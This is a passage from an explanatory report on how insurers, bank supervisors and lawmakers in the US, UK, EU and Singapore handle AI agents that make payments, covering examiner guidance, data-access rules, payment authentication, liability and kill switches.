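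An insurer would have to charge extra for the uncertainty, because nobody has published the figures it would need to tell these two cases apart. It might also have to change the premium after each model update.

One mistake can also affect many households at once. An insurer with 100,000 of these households would expect to pay about $9 million in claims in a normal year. If one faulty update caused a $5,000 loss for 5% of them on the same morning, the insurer would owe $25 million. It could prepare by holding a larger reserve, buying its own insurance or requiring developers to release updates gradually. It could also ask customers to cap each payment at $1,000, which would reduce the premium in the first example from $129 to about $26.

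## What regulators and lawmakers have done

Regulators can make companies prevent mistakes by AI agents, keep records of what the agents did and repay the people affected. By December 2026, they relied mostly on older payments and trading laws, which cover agents without mentioning them, and on guidance that customers cannot enforce. Several measures were still being revised and may have changed since the dates given.

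### The US guide for bank examiners

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that supervises national banks, issued a guide for bank examiners and announced it in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its new name for artificial intelligence after an executive order in September, so the term includes even a simple payment bot. The guide, OCC (2026), covers uses including payments, credit decisions and fraud detection.

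Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the OCC's guide applies to national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. That includes the main banking businesses of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citi. The guide does not cover Meta, OpenAI, state-chartered trust companies, or private individuals such as a son managing his mother's money.

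The OCC's main idea is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible harm from an agent grows. For example, it says a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Examiners may also consider whether an action can be reversed, how much freedom the system has and how sensitive its data is.

The guide sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Tier 1, the critical tier, covers partly or fully autonomous systems with a high impact on consumers or their money, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that this tier includes instant credit decisions and payment bots that act on their own. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*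 (2026) gives an agent's messages to customers as an example of Tier 2. Tier 4 covers human-controlled tools that expose no customer or financial data.

A bank's own bill-paying agent would probably be in Tier 1 if it acted without asking for approval, even if it followed only three fixed rules. But the tiers don't come with a fixed list of controls. One bank could cap such an agent's payments at $200 and another at $5,000, and both could defend their choice to an examiner.

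### When an approval counts as oversight

The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves an action before it happens and one who watches a system and can intervene. Either one needs enough knowledge, information, time and authority to reject or stop the system's actions. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* concludes that a process that is little more than clicking a button "will not necessarily provide meaningful oversight". PYMNTS, summarising a law firm's analysis, goes further and says that merely clicking "approve" does not count as real oversight. The milder wording fits better with the OCC's guide, which avoids absolute requirements.

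Greenberg Traurig adds that large numbers of approvals may weaken oversight, as they seem to have done among Anthropic's testers. An examiner could reasonably ask how many payments an employee rejected and whether she saw the original invoices. The guide sets no maximum number of approvals, so a bank has to decide how many one person can handle.

### Limits, records and kill switches

The guide suggests that a bank may write down what each system can do before using it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists possible contents, including who or what may start the system, which data it may use and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank can state these limits in a form it can test, such as "may move up to $200 between a customer's own accounts" rather than "helps customers manage their money."

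Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that a bank may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Under that approach, a persistent agent that paid the electricity bill from the account holding the rent money would have failed, whether or not the customer could still pay her rent. A bank that counted only actual losses would miss the failure if she could still pay.

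The bank may also keep an inventory of its AI systems that shows who is responsible for each one. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, describes records that let the bank reconstruct important actions, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse the harm. The records would help a customer who disputes a transfer made by the bank's own assistant, if she could get them.

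A payment agent can send money to the wrong people while running normally, so alarms that detect a crashed system would not catch the error. For this reason, the OCC mentions limits on how fast an agent can act, automatic cut-offs and kill switches. A lawyer at Polsinelli advises banks to record who can shut down each tool, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. Such a record matters at night, when the only employee with the right password may be asleep.

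After an error, the bank may identify everyone affected, work out each person's loss and have someone independent confirm the repayments. If a faulty update misdirected payments for 5,000 customers and only 600 complained, refunding only those who complained would leave the other 4,400 without a refund.

The guide says much less about who may send a customer's own agent to the bank. The OCC recognises agents from outside companies as a source of "channel risk", and Greenberg Traurig notes that a bank's resilience plans may need to allow for agents the bank does not control. The guide does not settle whether a bank must give Muse access or who pays if Muse makes a mistake.

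None of this is binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the guide and did not intend it to create enforceable standards. But examiners can use the guide to decide what to ask, then apply existing rules to the answers, so its use of the word "may" might not protect a bank that could not stop its own payment agent.

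### The Federal Reserve and the gap before November

In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, warned that weak controls become much more dangerous as AI moves from supplying information to acting for people. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he wanted banks to have controls and clear accountability in place before each step in that shift. He also suggested that banks share responsibility with their AI suppliers, as companies do with cloud computing. The 2026 guide does not go that far, because a bank generally remains accountable for AI it buys.

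On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their older guidance on the risks of financial models. The bulletin, OCC (2026), also withdrew the OCC's handbook on the subject. But the agencies left out generative and agentic AI because the technology was new and changing quickly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this left banks to work out the hardest questions themselves.

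The three agencies planned to ask banks and others about their use of AI, including AI agents, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The answers may shape later supervision. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI. A state-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve could follow the OCC's framework voluntarily, but its examiners might ask different questions.

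### A data-access rule that the bureau cannot enforce

The banks' dispute with Muse is partly about access, and Congress addressed access to financial data in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The CFPB issued a detailed rule under it in October 2024. It would require banks to share a customer's balances, transactions and upcoming bills with a company she chose, without charging a fee. The company could use the data only as needed for the service she wanted. Her permission would last up to a year, and she could withdraw it earlier.

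Banks challenged the rule in court, and the bureau decided to reconsider it. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished its review. So the rule had not been repealed, but it gave customers little practical help.

It would reduce the need to share passwords, because the required data connection could not rely on the customer's login. Banks would have to share the account details another company needs to start a payment, but they would not have to carry out an agent's payments. JPMorgan could still bar outside agents from logging in to send money.

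The statute gives rights to an individual or to "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". As part of its reconsideration, the bureau asked in August 2025 whether a "representative" should have to owe the customer a fiduciary duty. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, so if the bureau required this duty, OpenAI might have to accept it or depend on each bank's permission. The requirement could discourage hidden commissions but also leave customers with fewer agents to choose from.

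### Brokers and investment advisers

US securities law focuses on the firm that uses the software. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confirmed in 2017 that automated investment advisers owe the same kind of fiduciary duty as other registered advisers. A company that charged a customer for having an AI system choose her shares would usually have to register, act in her interest and keep business records for five years. A general assistant that only compared savings accounts would probably fall outside these rules, so they would not prevent its supplier from taking a $75 commission from a bank.

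In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The rule would have applied directly to a model that had learned to favour products that were profitable for the firm. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the problem is still covered by the existing duties of loyalty and disclosure.

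The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual report that AI agents might act without approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider limiting and tracking what agents do, and deciding where a person should step in. Like the OCC's guide, the report created no new duties.

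The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, is an older, binding rule that comes closer to enforcing limits outside the model. It requires brokers that give customers access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes, and to control these checks themselves. If an agent with $9,000 tried to buy $900,000 of shares, the broker's software should reject the order even if the agent had misread its balance. The rule would not stop a foolish trade that the agent could afford, and it does not cover transfers from a private crypto wallet.

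EU rules on automated trading, in force since 2018, go further on stopping software. An investment firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately in an emergency, although this cannot undo completed trades. The firm must also record who changed its trading software, who approved the change and when, so that an investigator could find out whether losses began after a new version.

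### British supervision

The FCA has relied on its existing rules for financial firms. Its Consumer Duty, which began in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Other rules make named senior managers personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. If Barclays used an agent that kept moving customers into poor savings accounts, the FCA could act against the bank and perhaps the responsible manager. It would find it harder to act against a foreign developer whose general-purpose assistant had chosen the account, unless the developer was providing a regulated service.

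In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting too long. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection and senior managers' duties apply to AI. In October 2026 the FCA released examples of good and poor practice that address part of this request, but the case studies do not create separate rules for agents.

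The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the larger banks' models. Since May 2024 it has expected some banks to list their models, test them independently and make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. These expectations can cover AI models, unlike the US guidance of April 2026. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions in a market. Checks at a single bank could miss this risk because it involves many agents failing together.

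### European payment rules

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive has governed most electronic payments since January 2018, and Britain has similar rules. A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. For many online payments, the customer must pass two independent checks, such as a code on her phone and a fingerprint. The approval must also be tied to a particular amount and payee.

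If a thief changed the account number after the customer approved an invoice, the payment would need a new approval. The rules suit an agent that pays while the customer is asleep less well. But they allow exceptions for some small payments, repeated payments and payments to recipients on a trusted list, and a household agent could use these exceptions to pay routine bills. A company that starts payments directly from customers' bank accounts generally needs a licence, or a partner that has one.

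Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare a payee's name with the account number before sending a transfer. This check should catch a forged invoice that gives the real roofer's name and a thief's account number. It would not catch the agent that chose another roofer with a similar name, because that company's name and account number would match.

In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on payment rules that would make banks refund many customers deceived by someone pretending to be the bank, but not those deceived by someone pretending to be, for example, a roofer. Britain already goes further, and since October 2024 its payment firms have generally had to refund people tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000. It is unclear whether tricking a customer's AI agent counts as tricking the customer.

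### The EU's AI Act and product liability

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk. In finance, these include assessing whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance. Moving money is not on the list, so paying bills would not by itself make an AI agent high-risk.

The strict duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A bank using AI for loan decisions will then have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and assign trained people with enough authority to oversee it. The system's provider will have to design it so that those people can interrupt it, and help them avoid trusting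 it too readily. These duties would not protect a family whose AI agent emptied a checking account unless the agent also had a high-risk use.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. EU countries must implement it through their own laws. It lets people claim for certain kinds of harm from a defective product, including injury, damage to personal property and destruction of personal data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Purely financial loss does not qualify, so a customer whose AI agent sent €5,000 to the wrong roofer would probably have to rely on contract or another law.

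In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The customer would still have to get evidence from the company she wanted to sue.

### Singapore's guidelines

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk, including the risks of AI agents, for all the financial institutions it regulates. Firms would list their uses of AI and judge the importance of each by its possible impact, complexity and how much they rely on it. Boards and senior managers would oversee the risks, and firms would have a year to adapt after the final version is issued.

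The guidelines would require an insurer that used the same program to sort letters and pay claims to assess each use separately. This addresses the problem of AI spreading through a firm without anyone knowing what it does. The guidelines would not cover a customer's own shopping agent.

Another Singapore agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to require a person's approval at important points, such as before an action that is hard to reverse. It also notes that people may approve too readily. The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it does not automatically face a penalty.

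### State laws on AI as a person

The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood in various ways, which rules out the most ambitious version of the view that AI may decide. These laws make it harder for a court to recognise software as an owner or trustee, but they do not prevent a bank customer from giving an AI agent her password.

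Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar their recognition as entities that can own, control or hold title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would also bar them from serving as company directors or managers, which would rule out Li's artificial directors in Ohio. The owner or user would generally be responsible for harm an AI system causes, although a developer could be liable for a defective product. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends on 31 December 2026.

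The word "control" could cause confusion, but the better reading seems to be that the bill would stop the law from treating a program as an independent account holder. A customer could still let an AI agent pay from an account she owns. If the bill instead barred every program from controlling money in practice, it might affect automatic bill payments as well as AI agents.

The bill would prevent an owner from blaming a wallet's software as though it were a separate person, but it would not help the owner recover money the software sent to a thief. Placing most responsibility on users could also give developers less reason to prevent mistakes, depending on how courts applied the exception for defects.

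### Changing trust law

Federal rules already require national banks that manage trusts to review, at least once a year, the investments in each account for which they choose investments, and to keep records for three years after the account closes. If the grandmother used such a bank, it could not let an AI system run her investments for 20 years without a review. But the rules do not specify how much of the review a bank may leave to software, and they do not apply to her son.

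Brown has called for statutory guidance on trustees' use of AI. This would be most useful where the English rules on agents are hard to apply to software. Parliament could say whether a trustee who carefully chooses an AI supplier gets the same protection as one who carefully chooses a stockbroker. It could also require trustees to record when a program influenced a decision about a beneficiary. If a trustee refused a request for medical costs because software had ranked it low, the beneficiary would then have some evidence with which to challenge the decision.

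Guidance could let software pay an approved school bill but leave a person to decide which grandchild receives money. It would not cover how the son should choose between university and medical treatment.

The Law Commission for England and Wales raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality in a July 2025 discussion paper, but made no formal proposal. Legal personality could let a beneficiary sue an AI trustee, but the claim would be worth little if the system had no money or insurance.

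### Who can authorise, record and stop an agent

On 16 November 2026, financial officials in different parts of the world raised similar concerns about AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). They said that institutions must remain accountable for their own agents and need to know whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. Existing measures deal much better with the first of these concerns.

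| Measure | Status | Who may authorise the agent or action | Records | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC guide | Non-binding, November 2026 | The bank | An inventory and records of important actions, as suggestions | The bank, as a suggestion |
| US data-access rule | Final in 2024, enforcement blocked in October 2025 | The customer, for data sharing | Proof of permission for at least three years | The customer, by withdrawing permission |
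| US market access rule | Binding | The broker, for access to an exchange | The broker's controls and its reviews of them | The broker, before an order reaches the exchange |
| EU and UK payment rules | Binding | The account holder | Evidence that the bank properly authenticated the payment | The customer, usually only until the bank receives the order |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Main duties delayed to December 2027 | The organisation using the system | Automatic logs for at least six months | A trained person with authority |
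| Singapore's financial guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | The financial firm | An inventory of AI uses | The firm, through human oversight |

A bank that runs its own agent can decide what the agent may do, record each action and switch it off. When a customer brings her own agent, no single party has all of those powers. She gives the instruction, the developer stores the conversation and runs the model, and the bank sees the login or payment.

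A shared record would help. The customer could sign a mandate naming one roofer and $5,000, the developer could keep a log of the agent's steps, and the bank could keep the payment instruction. None of the measures in the table requires all three to keep matching records for an ordinary household payment. AP2 could supply part of such a record, but it is voluntary.

Pressing "disconnect" in an agent's app may not stop the agent, because the bank may still accept the old password. A useful rule would require the developer to stop the agent promptly and tell the bank, and require the bank to reject later instructions. It would also need to cover payments already on their way when the customer presses the button.

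In a family trust, someone has to hold these powers after the settlor dies. While the son is well, he can sign the agent's mandate, keep its records and cancel its access. If he becomes ill, a second adult may need authority to stop payments but not to make them. The measures for banks do not provide for this in an ordinary family, so the grandmother, as settlor, would need to put it in the trust document.
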